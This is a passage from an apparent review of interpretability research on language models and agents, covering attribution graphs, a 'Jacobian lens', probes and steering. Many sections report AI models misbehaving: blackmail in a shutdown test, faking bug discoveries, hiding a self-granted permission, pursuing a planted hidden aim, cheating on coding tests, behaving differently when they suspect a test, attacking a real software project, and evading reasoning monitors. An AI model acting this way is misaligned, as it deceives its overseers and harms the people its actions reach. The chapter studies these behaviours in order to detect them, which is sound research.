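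The success rate would probably fall too, because an agent spends much of its time finding and copying things from earlier in the text, such as a file name from a search result. This copying depends on attention patterns that the graph doesn't explain, as in the Aunt Sally example.

Choosing which tokens to trace is also difficult. For the agent that fixed the invoices, the "0" in the repaired line is an obvious choice, but a graph of that token might show only that the agent had read the faulty function, and not its much earlier decision to search for "total". In a week-long run by an AGI-scale system, an investigator might not know which of several million tokens contained the decision that mattered.

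Graphing whole turns could shorten the work considerably. At two hours per graph, a run with 100 turns would take 200 hours. But each graph would be larger than the ones the two-hour figure is based on, and averaging over a turn could obscure a decision the agent made at a single word.

### Why a graph for one prompt doesn't explain the model

An attribution graph covers one output on one prompt. Its error nodes and attention patterns are specific to that prompt, so the researchers had to repeat the analysis when they replaced Dallas with Oakland. The two graphs were similar, but the first did not guarantee that they would be.

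A model may use different features each time it does the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they considered shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

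A general explanation would need connections that hold for every prompt. The transcoder has fixed weights between its features, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues can filter these out by favoring pairs of features that are often active together, but this also hides cases where one feature reliably prevents another from activating, as when features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" feature.

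The researchers came closest to a general explanation with two-digit addition. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the size of the total along one path and works out its last digit along another, then combines them to get 95. When asked how it did this, Haiku described carrying the 1, as taught in school. There are only 10,000 two-digit additions, so the researchers could run all of them and see exactly when each feature was active. The results led them to correct some of their labels for features. From examples in ordinary text, they had thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9.

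Nobody can list every situation an agent might face, so a wrong label or a missing circuit could go unnoticed. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their current methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

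## Reading unspoken reasoning and hidden aims in Claude models

Reading a circuit graph takes an hour or two, and each graph covers a single word of output. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a much quicker tool, the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at any point in a text into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the model had written anything, the researchers could see signs that it recognised it was being tested. When they removed those signs from its activations, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail.

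### Turning activations into words

Activations in a middle layer are numbers that affect what the model writes later. Raising one slightly causes small shifts in the model's final list of numbers, both at that position in the text and at later ones. A table of all these effects is called a Jacobian matrix.

A table from a single text would be misleading, because the same concept serves different purposes in different texts. In one text, a middle number might move a final number by 1.2 times its own change, and in another by 0.8 times. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the effects over a thousand texts similar to the model's training data:

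$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \text{ over all texts and all positions } t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final list of activations at the same position or a later one. Averaging keeps whatever generally makes the model more likely to output a word and removes most of what is specific to one text.

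To read a new list of activations, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale it, and apply the model's own last layer $W$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

In other words, they replace all the remaining layers with their average effect and see which words come out on top.

Suppose a model has a width of two. Its last layer scores "spider" by the first number and "ant" by the second, but a middle layer stores the two concepts the other way round. Then

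$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the rescaling, "spider" scores 3 and "ant" scores 0.2. The logit lens, an older method, skips $J$ and would wrongly rank "ant" first. In real models the two methods agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable words in earlier layers.

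The matrices need computing only once per model, and each reading then takes one multiplication per layer. For a model as wide as Kimi K3, each matrix would contain about 51 million numbers, very few compared with the model's 2.8 trillion weights.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The lens ranked the word "spider" highly at the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

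To test whether the model was using "spider", they swapped its strength in the activations with that of "ant" and changed nothing else. In the toy model, this would change $(0.2, 3)$ to $(3, 0.2)$. The real model's answer changed to "6".

The animal seems to be a separate step from the answer, because swapping the animals worked about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers. If the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

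Across 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. It mostly failed where the original word had been only weakly active.

This is the same kind of result as the Dallas and Austin circuit-tracing experiment, but it didn't require training a replacement model with millions of features. The lens can also show several silent steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the list first, then "42" some layers later, and finally "49".

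### The part of the model the lens can read

About 25 of these word directions are active at each position in the middle layers. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, so the lens doesn't show most of what the model computes.

But that small part matters a great deal for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate detector for each unspoken step, such as "China" in a question about China that never names the country. They split each detector's direction into a part made of lens words and a remainder. Swapping the lens-word part changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, though it was much larger, did so in 28%. That fell to 6% when they stopped the change from leaking back into the lens words.

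Other work does not rely on these words. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and asked it to name a famous author in that language. It answered Gabriel García Márquez, but after they swapped "Spanish" for "French", it answered Victor Hugo. When they instead asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish with or without the swap.

The researchers then removed the ten most active lens words at every position, except words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on school maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text and did not have to be held in the activations.

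This is mostly good news for someone looking for a harmful plan, because working out a new scheme in an unfamiliar situation is more like answering the two-step questions than like writing Spanish. But the researchers warn that training could reinforce a bad habit until it became as automatic as grammar, and the lens might then miss it.

They called the readable part a "global workspace", after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Anthropic invited replies, including one from Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Using the lens to find hidden reasoning doesn't depend on the answer.

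### Blackmail and the suspicion of a test

In one well-known safety test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The test shows whether the assistant will blackmail him.

Near the start of the prompt, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". It showed "leverage" and "scandal" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when the model reached the news of the shutdown. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

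Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words related to tests and fiction, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs containing a statement that the situation was a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the runs came from only six versions of the prompt. A stronger objection is that deleting 28 directions could have disturbed the model in some other way. The model's written reasoning makes this less likely. With the directions removed, it treated the shutdown as real and, in the bad runs, argued that blackmail was its only option.

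It still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds. So recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

Recognising the test may have affected the model's behaviour even when it didn't mention the test in writing. Without the deletion, about 52 runs contained no mention of a test, and the model attempted blackmail in none of them. If it had been as likely to attempt blackmail in those runs as it was after the deletion, we would expect about four attempts. This evidence is only suggestive, since the rate may vary between prompts.

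### Signs of deceit during ordinary work

The lens also gave warnings in audits of Anthropic's other models. Before the release of Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to find a bug in an operating system's core code. It failed, then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

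In another case, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress. The lens had listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, which suggests that the model treated them as an attempt to manipulate it. An auditor who saw only the reply might have concluded that the model had overlooked the results.

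Anthropic has also used a method that describes activations in whole sentences. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the evidence and passed this off as tidying up. The method described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Sentences are easier to understand than lists of words, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods like this cost more and are more likely to describe things that aren't in the activations.

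People chose all these cases after seeing what the model did, which weakens them as evidence because a striking word in the lens is easier to notice when you already know the outcome. To rely on the lens as an alarm, a developer would also need to know how often "fraud" appears when a model is honestly helping an accountant look for fraud.

### Looking for an aim that someone planted

In a fairer test, people would look for an aim hidden in a model without being told what it is. Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators ran such a test in 2025, before the lens existed (Marks et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

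Researchers planted a hidden aim in a model by training it on documents about reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models had odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. Further training taught the model to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. A user who asked for a banana bread recipe might get one with chocolate in it and not suspect the reason.

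Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, examined features from sparse autoencoders, and prompted the model in ways that exposed its habits. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find the aim.

The result suggests that inside access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights themselves contributed, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data. The data also contained documents that described the biases outright. If a model developed a harmful aim by itself during training, no document would describe it. Four teams are also too few to estimate how often such an investigation would succeed.

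Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in a version of the model without the planted aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the model with the aim.

However, they already knew the secret. Someone who didn't would have seen the two words in a list of mostly ordinary ones, such as "assistant" and "chat". The two words could equally reflect a concern about bias in the model's training, so a blind auditor would have a good lead but would still have to work out the aim.

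A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to write a credit-card number checker and made its reply begin with "I", the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "trick". Across 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens often listed words like these for this model and almost never for a clean version.

The same words had appeared earlier in training, after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating. So they may partly reflect what the model had read rather than an intention to deceive. Later safety training reduced both the signal and the misbehaviour but removed neither.

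Both tests used artificial aims that training had instilled through text, and such aims are probably easier to express in words. An aim that emerged over months of practice on real tasks might be harder to put into words.

### Models that know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It undermines any inspection based on behaviour, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so in real use.

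In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that such signs appeared in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Its main criticism is that Anthropic's safety report on the model gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

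Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

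The highest figure comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

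Considering the possibility of a test is not the same as believing in it, and a careful model might do so and behave identically either way. But a rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model misbehaves in 7% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects one 96% of the time, testers will see misbehaviour in

$$0.04 \times 7\% = 0.28\%$$

of runs, or about one in 360. A test with 180 runs would have about a 60% chance of finding nothing. These figures come from different models, so the result is an illustration and not an estimate for either.

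Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, concludes that if models often detect audits and can hide bad aims during them, auditors shouldn't expect to catch even a thoroughly misaligned model. It suggests measuring how well models can do this, to decide how much to trust a clean audit.

Bad behaviour still matters even if the model thought it was in a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

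When a model writes that it suspects a test, the statement can therefore be an excuse, or at least a poor guide to what the model would do if it knew whether it was being tested. Deleting the suspicion from the activations, as in the blackmail experiment, is a more direct check, but it works only if the researchers find every direction that carries the suspicion. A model that recognised tests through a pattern that no short phrase describes would keep that ability.

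### What the lens can't show

Each entry in the lens is a single token, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in text that a model reads) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. A concept without a short name may be scattered over many weak entries. Gurnee and colleagues have a method for adding phrases, but someone must choose the phrases first.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The researchers can't tell whether nothing there is ready to be put into words or the average effect is too crude a guide so far from the output. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to them.

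The lens also shows which concepts are present but not how the model combines them. A list with "executive", "blackmail" and "refuse" could come from a model that was planning blackmail, had just rejected it, or expected the executive to refuse. Circuit tracing can sometimes show the connections, but it takes much longer. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the list.

It is uncertain how well these methods work in small models. The swaps succeeded less often in Haiku 4.5, and the researchers leave open whether smaller models have a weaker version of the same structure or none. The improvement from Haiku to Sonnet is encouraging for very large systems, but Opus did no better than Sonnet.

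### How much reasoning has moved out of the text

Until recently, the easiest way to follow a model's reasoning was to read the text it wrote while working through a problem. Providers hide this text from customers, but the developers can still inspect it. The text is most useful when the model can't solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, because a complicated plan must then appear in the text.

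OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has weakened that assumption. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any steps. 凤凰网 reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long Astra took, and ability in maths may not transfer to planning a cyberattack.

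Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra followed OpenAI's instructions to alter its reasoning text in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning settings, Astra succeeded in some simulated attacks while writing no reasoning and only using tools. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to keep it out of texts tens of thousands of words long.

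The trend seems to have continued in the next version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning, and that it shows more signs of evaluation awareness.

Sources disagree on why Astra writes out its reasoning less often. The opinion article *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) attributes this to an unconfirmed design that sends intermediate results back through the model several times before producing a word. The news site The Information reported that a new technique might have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. According to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, OpenAI disputes that report but accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, which it says it didn't intend.

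### Whether a lens for words would still work

If models do more within one ordinary pass through their layers, the lens could become more useful. The experiment with school maths problems suggests that a model relies more on its readable activations when it can't write its steps down. The unwritten steps might still appear in the lens, as "21" and "42" did.

Silent reasoning may also be harder to disguise than written reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, it copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept still reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial. The word "damn" also reached the top five in most trials. Other wordings of the instruction suppressed the concept somewhat better, and a model with a strong incentive to hide something might learn to do so.

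The limited capacity of this space could become a problem, however. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six at a time. The model also struggled to solve a multi-step sum silently while keeping another concept active. A model that can silently solve a 40-minute problem must either use this space far more efficiently or do much of the work elsewhere in its activations. Running the lens on such a model while it works would help show which.

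A looping design would be even harder to read. A model with K3's 93 layers that looped four times would run 372 layer steps before each word. The lens already works poorly in the first third of an ordinary model, and in the looped one, everything before the last pass would be at least 93 layer steps from the output. But each pass would use the same layers, so the same lens matrices might work on every pass if the model kept its concepts in a consistent form.

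Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have a special role inside current models because words are all these models can produce. They predict that models that generate images could develop a visual counterpart. By the same logic, a system that mostly passed activations to itself, and only occasionally wrote for people, would have less need to keep its intermediate steps close to words. Researchers could still train probes or dictionaries on those activations, since neither requires a concept to have a name, but they would then have to work out what each direction meant.

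Training could also make the lens unreliable, even if the model's design stayed the same. In one experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful ethical answers when someone interrupted a task to ask what principles applied. In later tests without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens, and the model's dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers deleted the new words from the model's activations, the score rose to 0.22, so the words reflected a real improvement on this benchmark. But a developer who trained a model until "fake" and "secretly" disappeared from the lens might get an honest model, or one that still deceived people but no longer represented the deception in words.

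## Looking inside language-model agents during long tasks

The Jacobian lens shows which concepts are active at one point in one text. An agent's run contains many such points, and the agent acts on the world between them. The first studies of tool-using agents have mostly focused on the moment just before the agent's next action. Researchers can often predict that action and sometimes change it, but have had much less success explaining it.

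### Predicting whether an agent needs a tool

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether her payment has arrived. If the agent answers without looking this up, it is guessing, and a log would reveal the mistake only after the agent had replied. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to detect such mistakes before the agent acts.

One study examined two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, using a public collection of agent runs. The researchers cut each run off just before a step, gave the model the text up to that point, and averaged its activations over the last 32 tokens. Sparse autoencoders turned the averages into features. From these features, one linear probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call was low, medium or high risk. Low-risk calls mostly looked something up, while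 high-risk calls included sending messages, deleting accounts and running system commands.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| **Is a tool needed?** | | |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 52% | 51% |
| Probe on autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| **How risky is the call?** | | |
| Always answering "low" | 89% | 87% |
| Probe on autoencoder features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
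| Probe on raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The first probe is clearly better than guessing. The risk probe scores higher, at 90.3%, but always answering "low" would score almost as well. Unlike a constant "low", the risk probe flagged 49 of the 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of the 89 for Gemma. It still missed about three in ten high-risk calls, the ones a bank would most want to stop.

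As in Google DeepMind's tests, probes on the raw activations did better. Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder because an auditor can see which features triggered a warning. However, the main features for tool need had labels such as "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language", from which an auditor would learn little. The risk features were easier to interpret, since several concerned passwords and accounts. But on a second benchmark with different tools, the risk probe matched the correct labels less than half the time. In one share-trading task, it rated all five steps as high risk, including a simple request for account information.

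### Whether the signal controls the action

A probe may detect what the situation requires rather than what the model has decided to do. When GPT-OSS worked through held-back tasks itself, it skipped 34.2% of the tool calls it should have made. The probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions, roughly the same rate at which it recognised steps that required a tool in general. If it were detecting the model's intention to call a tool, it should have missed most of the steps where the model had no such intention. It probably detects that the task requires a tool, which makes it useful for flagging skipped calls but doesn't explain why the model skipped them.

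Tatsat and Shater also deleted the ten most important features, which flipped the probe's answer on four of ten GPT-OSS steps. But they deleted the features only from the probe's input, so the model's own behaviour couldn't change. Their findings are therefore correlational, and they leave the causal test to future work.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran such a test on two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their probes could usually tell whether the model would call a tool before it had written a word of reasoning. They then steered the models along the difference between the average activations when the model called a tool and when it didn't:

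$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{tool}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, the push changed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the model reasoned before acting, depending on the model, the benchmark and the sign of $\alpha$. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. This is good evidence that the activations help cause the decision, though the wide range suggests they are often only part of the cause.

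The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the interference. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned that the user wanted to hear the song and that the tool controlled the sound, and it set the volume to 100. The reasoning often justified the altered decision, so a reader of the log could find a plausible explanation for an action the researchers had caused.

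### Why a web agent clicks on things that aren't there

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to explain a more specific failure. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, carry out 300 tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of every action available on the page, with instructions to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, when it could have clicked "Shop".

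The logit lens showed the model's predictions converging on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in its later layers. The model seemed to have selected a strategy that was sensible for websites in general without checking whether it suited this one.

A probe could predict the mistake before the model had written anything, ranking an invented action above a valid one 80% of the time. Steering against the probe's direction as the model began to name the page element turned 85% of the invented actions into valid ones, but also turned 7% of valid actions into invented ones. Judging by the reported percentages, the test covered only 41 invented actions. An action counted as "valid" if it was on the list, even if it was useless for the task.

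How useful steering would be depends on how often the agent invents actions. Out of 1,000 actions by this agent, 326 would be invented. Steering every action would repair about 278 of them and spoil about 47 of the other 674, reducing the total to 95. If a better agent invented only ten actions in 1,000 and the same rates applied, steering would repair eight or nine and spoil about 69. A developer would then have to steer only when the probe gave a warning, and even then false alarms could outnumber real ones.

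The team then looked for the parts of the model responsible, with little success. The best combination of changes to attention heads and feed-forward steps repaired only 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying single feed-forward steps produced invalid actions, but some were strings of nonsense, unlike the plausible "Search" boxes the model normally invents. A ready-made sparse autoencoder didn't help, because the features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words.

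The steering result is causal evidence that the direction affects the outcome, but it doesn't explain what led the model to invent the search box. The direction may also be specific to one prompt format. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format, the share repaired fell from 85% to 58%.

### Drawing a map of an agent's strategy

All these studies examine one step at a time. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recorded runs, without looking at activations, to map how an agent moves from step to step. A language model sorts the actions and results into categories and merges categories that mean the same thing. It then labels every step of every run, which turns a long log into a short sequence of labels.

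The Alergia algorithm arranges the sequences in a tree that branches wherever two runs differ. It then merges points in the tree if what follows them is similar enough. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them.

Suppose the invoice agent makes ten runs and the labels are "search", "edit", "test" and "done". It always edits after searching and tests after editing. It runs 16 tests in total. After ten of them it finishes, after four it edits again, and after two it goes back to searching. The estimated probabilities are

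$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.125 & 0.25 & 0 & 0.625 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rows for the current state and columns for the next, both in the order given above. The third row shows that the agent finishes after 62.5% of tests. The map also makes predictions. The chance that a run needs more than three tests is $0.375^3$, or about 5%, and if many more runs than that went round the loop, something about the agent or its tasks would have changed.

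The map leaves out the model's reasons. Suppose that in two of the ten runs the agent made the tests pass by changing them. If the labelling model called this "edit" as well, the dishonest runs would look the same as the honest ones. Finer labels would separate them, but someone would have to know that the difference mattered. As with distillation, rare behaviour is also likely to be missing. If something happens in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that 20 runs will contain no example of it.

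Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mapped an agent's behavior using 20 runs of security testing on each of 12 practice computers. One map had 57 states, which they cut to seven by keeping only the shortest routes to success. Another showed that the agent finished immediately in only 30% of cases after finding everything it needed. Otherwise it kept exploring, which the researchers couldn't explain.

The maps contain usable knowledge. A much smaller model succeeded in one of 60 attempts by itself, and in 23 of 60 when software tracked its position on the map and suggested one step at a time. But the model was tested on the same computers the maps described, so the maps may have supplied solutions to those tasks more than a general strategy. The team hasn't tested whether people find the maps helpful, and expects difficulties with long runs and varied tasks.

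### Following one mistake through a long run

Suppose the shop now asks its agent to move ten years of invoices into a new accounting system, a job that takes 600 steps. At step 40, the agent reads a settings file and writes in its notes that all prices include tax, but this is true only of recent invoices. At step 90, the harness shortens the conversation to save space, dropping the settings file but keeping the note. At step 300, a second agent relies on the note to convert the older invoices. At step 580, the totals don't match the shop's bank records.

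The cause lies 540 steps before its visible effect. Real runs show the same kind of delay on a smaller scale. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half the runs had made the decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, and half had shown an outward sign of trouble by about step 16. The runs used models from 2025 and averaged about 35 steps. If the delay between the error and its first outward sign grew in proportion to the run's length, it would be about 150 steps in a run of 600, though this is a crude extrapolation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that first errors tend to come early, and that the agents' accuracy never recovered afterwards.

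Finding the decisive step after a failure is hard, even with the complete transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find it in the logs of failed multi-agent runs. The best accuracy was 52% on logs averaging nine steps and 39% on logs averaging 29. The same method is unlikely to work well on 600-step logs.

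Part of the agent's state is also stored outside the model. An investigator who used the lens at step 300 might see nothing wrong, because the fault was in a file and the second agent's model read the note and applied it correctly. Zhu and colleagues point out that interpretability tools don't show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. An experiment can also miss a cause because of the agent's memory. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list of available actions, the web agent often still made the same choice, because it had used the same page element before and could copy it from its history.

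To check whether the note caused the failure, the investigator could delete it and rerun the task from step 41. But each tool result affects what the agent does next, so the new run could soon look nothing like the original. Aghzal and colleagues saw this happen when they removed a single action the web agent had chosen and let it continue. By the next step, it picked the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time.

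The investigator would therefore have to compare many runs with and without the note. If deleting the note cut the failure rate from 50% to 25%, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 60 runs of each kind, by a standard calculation. That is practical for invoices but not when each run takes a week, and it is impossible if the agent's actions can't be undone.

The second agent complicates this further, because neither agent did anything absurd. The first wrote down what its file suggested, and the second relied on what the first had written. In the longer logs from Zheng and colleagues' study of failures, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. Knowing which agent was at fault would help the shop's programmer only a little if that agent had taken 300 steps. A company that ran thousands of agents at once would also have to work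 out which runs had affected one another, for example by changing a shared file.

### Agents that keep learning

When an agent learns only by adding to its notes and skill files, an explanation of its model remains correct but covers a shrinking share of the agent's knowledge. If the developer also keeps training the model on new experience, the explanation goes out of date.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues measured how quickly a sparse autoencoder goes out of date as its model is retrained (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026). They retrained two small language models five times in a row, each time on text that the previous version had written. For comparison, they retrained copies on the same amount of ordinary text. The original autoencoder fitted the models trained on generated text progressively worse than it fitted the copies, although in the larger model this depended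 strongly on the layer.

Training the autoencoder further on each new version mostly restored its ability to reconstruct the activations. But in the smaller model, individual entries remained less useful for recognising particular concepts. Gupte and colleagues explain that this can happen through a rotation like the one that hides a model's last layer from outsiders. After the rotation, the entries together still reconstruct the activations perfectly, but a concept that one entry used to represent may be spread over several. A developer who checked only the reconstruction error would not notice that the old labels had stopped being accurate.

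This experiment is a harsh version of learning during deployment, because training on their own text made the models much worse at predicting human writing, whereas a developer would presumably keep only updates that improved the agent. The agent's features might then change more slowly, or in more important ways as it acquired new skills. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) suggests training the autoencoder alongside the model to keep them matched. That could keep the dictionary accurate, but people would still have to check whether the labels fit the features.

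Investigators would also need old versions of the weights. To examine the decision at step 40, they can feed the saved text back into the model and recompute its activations, but only with the weights the agent had at the time. If a developer updated a model the size of Kimi K3 every night, a year of copies would take up about 570 terabytes. A large company could easily store that much, but it would have to start saving copies before anything went wrong.

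### Reading the log or explaining the whole system

Zhu and colleagues argue that agents need explanations of the whole system because explanations of separate parts can't simply be added together. For example, one tool might highlight the words a model relied on, while a log lists the commands it ran, but there is no common scale for deciding which contained the fault. They call for tools that trace causes across steps, and for test systems with deliberately planted failures. They support their case with arguments and do not report an experiment.

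Agents may also be easier to follow than a single pass through a model's layers, because they have to put their tool calls, notes and messages to other agents into text or code, while a pass leaves only numbers. People can learn a lot from these records. Zhao and colleagues had two annotators label every failed run, including the step with the decisive error, and the annotators agreed closely, though both had seen the same AI-written draft, which probably raised the agreement. Logs can also help while an agent is still working. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for visible signs of drift, such as departures from the plan. When it steered agents back, many of the riskiest kinds of drift no longer appeared in the finished runs.

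However, logs can reveal a problem too late. In *Strained Coherence* (2026), the warning sign studied in coding agents' text first appeared a median of 84% of the way through failed runs. Logs can also mislead, as the "Baby Shark" example shows, and models increasingly reason without writing anything down. Activations might reveal problems earlier. In *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), probes on a small model could detect at each step whether an agent in a simulated world was on course to succeed, though the tasks were simple and the model was old.

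The two kinds of evidence can be combined. Zheng and colleagues found that a small Qwen model, when asked, named the decisive step in at most 14% of the short logs. A probe on the model's activations found the step in 48% of them, close to the best frontier model's score, but the probe had to be trained on labelled failures.

Much of what Zhu and colleagues ask for seems to be careful record-keeping. If the harness recorded who wrote each note, what the writer had just read and who used the note later, the shop's programmer could trace the wrong totals from step 580 to step 40 without interpretability methods. The record couldn't show whether the agent wrote the note out of carelessness or to mislead the second agent. Investigators would have to look for evidence of that in the model's activations at step 40.

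## Using AI agents to do the reverse engineering

A person searching an agent's activations for a motive could take a year to trace even one token in every hundred. The main hope for studying larger systems is that AI agents will do the work. Agents can already explain small circuits for less than two dollars per circuit, but they are worse at checking whether their explanations are true.

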